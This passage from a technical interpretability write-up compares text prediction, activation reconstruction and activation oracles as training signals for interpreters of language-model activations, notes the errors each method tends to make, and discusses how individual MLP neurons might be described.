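Predicting text and rebuilding activations avoid that problem, since the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. But both train a model to capture whatever improves its score, which may not be what a researcher wants to find. A predictive concept decoder is trained to predict the next 16 tokens of web pages. A concept that affects a model's behaviour much later in a conversation, or only in conversations unlike web pages, would do little to lower the loss, so training would do little to make the encoder keep it.

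Reconstruction rewards describing the units that contribute most to the vector. If a neuron independently accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations, describing it perfectly can raise the FVE by at most 0.01, while describing the overall theme of the text may raise it by 0.3. Because a description has limited space, it will probably omit the neuron, however important the neuron is for safety.

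| Training signal | Where the answers come from | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unit labels | an explainer that reads activating texts | overly broad or incomplete descriptions |
| Questions about a prompt | instructions, labelled datasets and text | confident guesses; answers from the recovered prompt |
| Predicting text | the next tokens of a passage | missing concepts that don't affect the next few words |
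| Reconstruction | the activation itself | false details on the right theme; missing small contributions |

None of these studies tested whether its interpreter can describe individual MLP neurons. One could run a natural language autoencoder on the texts that activate a neuron most and look for what the descriptions share, but each description would cover everything the model represents at the token being described. The method would also require generating about 4.6 billion tokens for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, assuming ten descriptions of about 500 tokens for each sign of every neuron.

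An activation oracle offers a more direct way. Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracles the difference between two activations, a kind of input the oracles had never trained on. If researchers switch off one neuron and subtract the new activation right after that layer from the old one, the difference is the neuron's output weights multiplied by the neuron's own activation. The oracle could describe this vector without having seen any neuron labels. But it would describe what the neuron writes, which for a neuron like 8079 may be quite different from what activates it.
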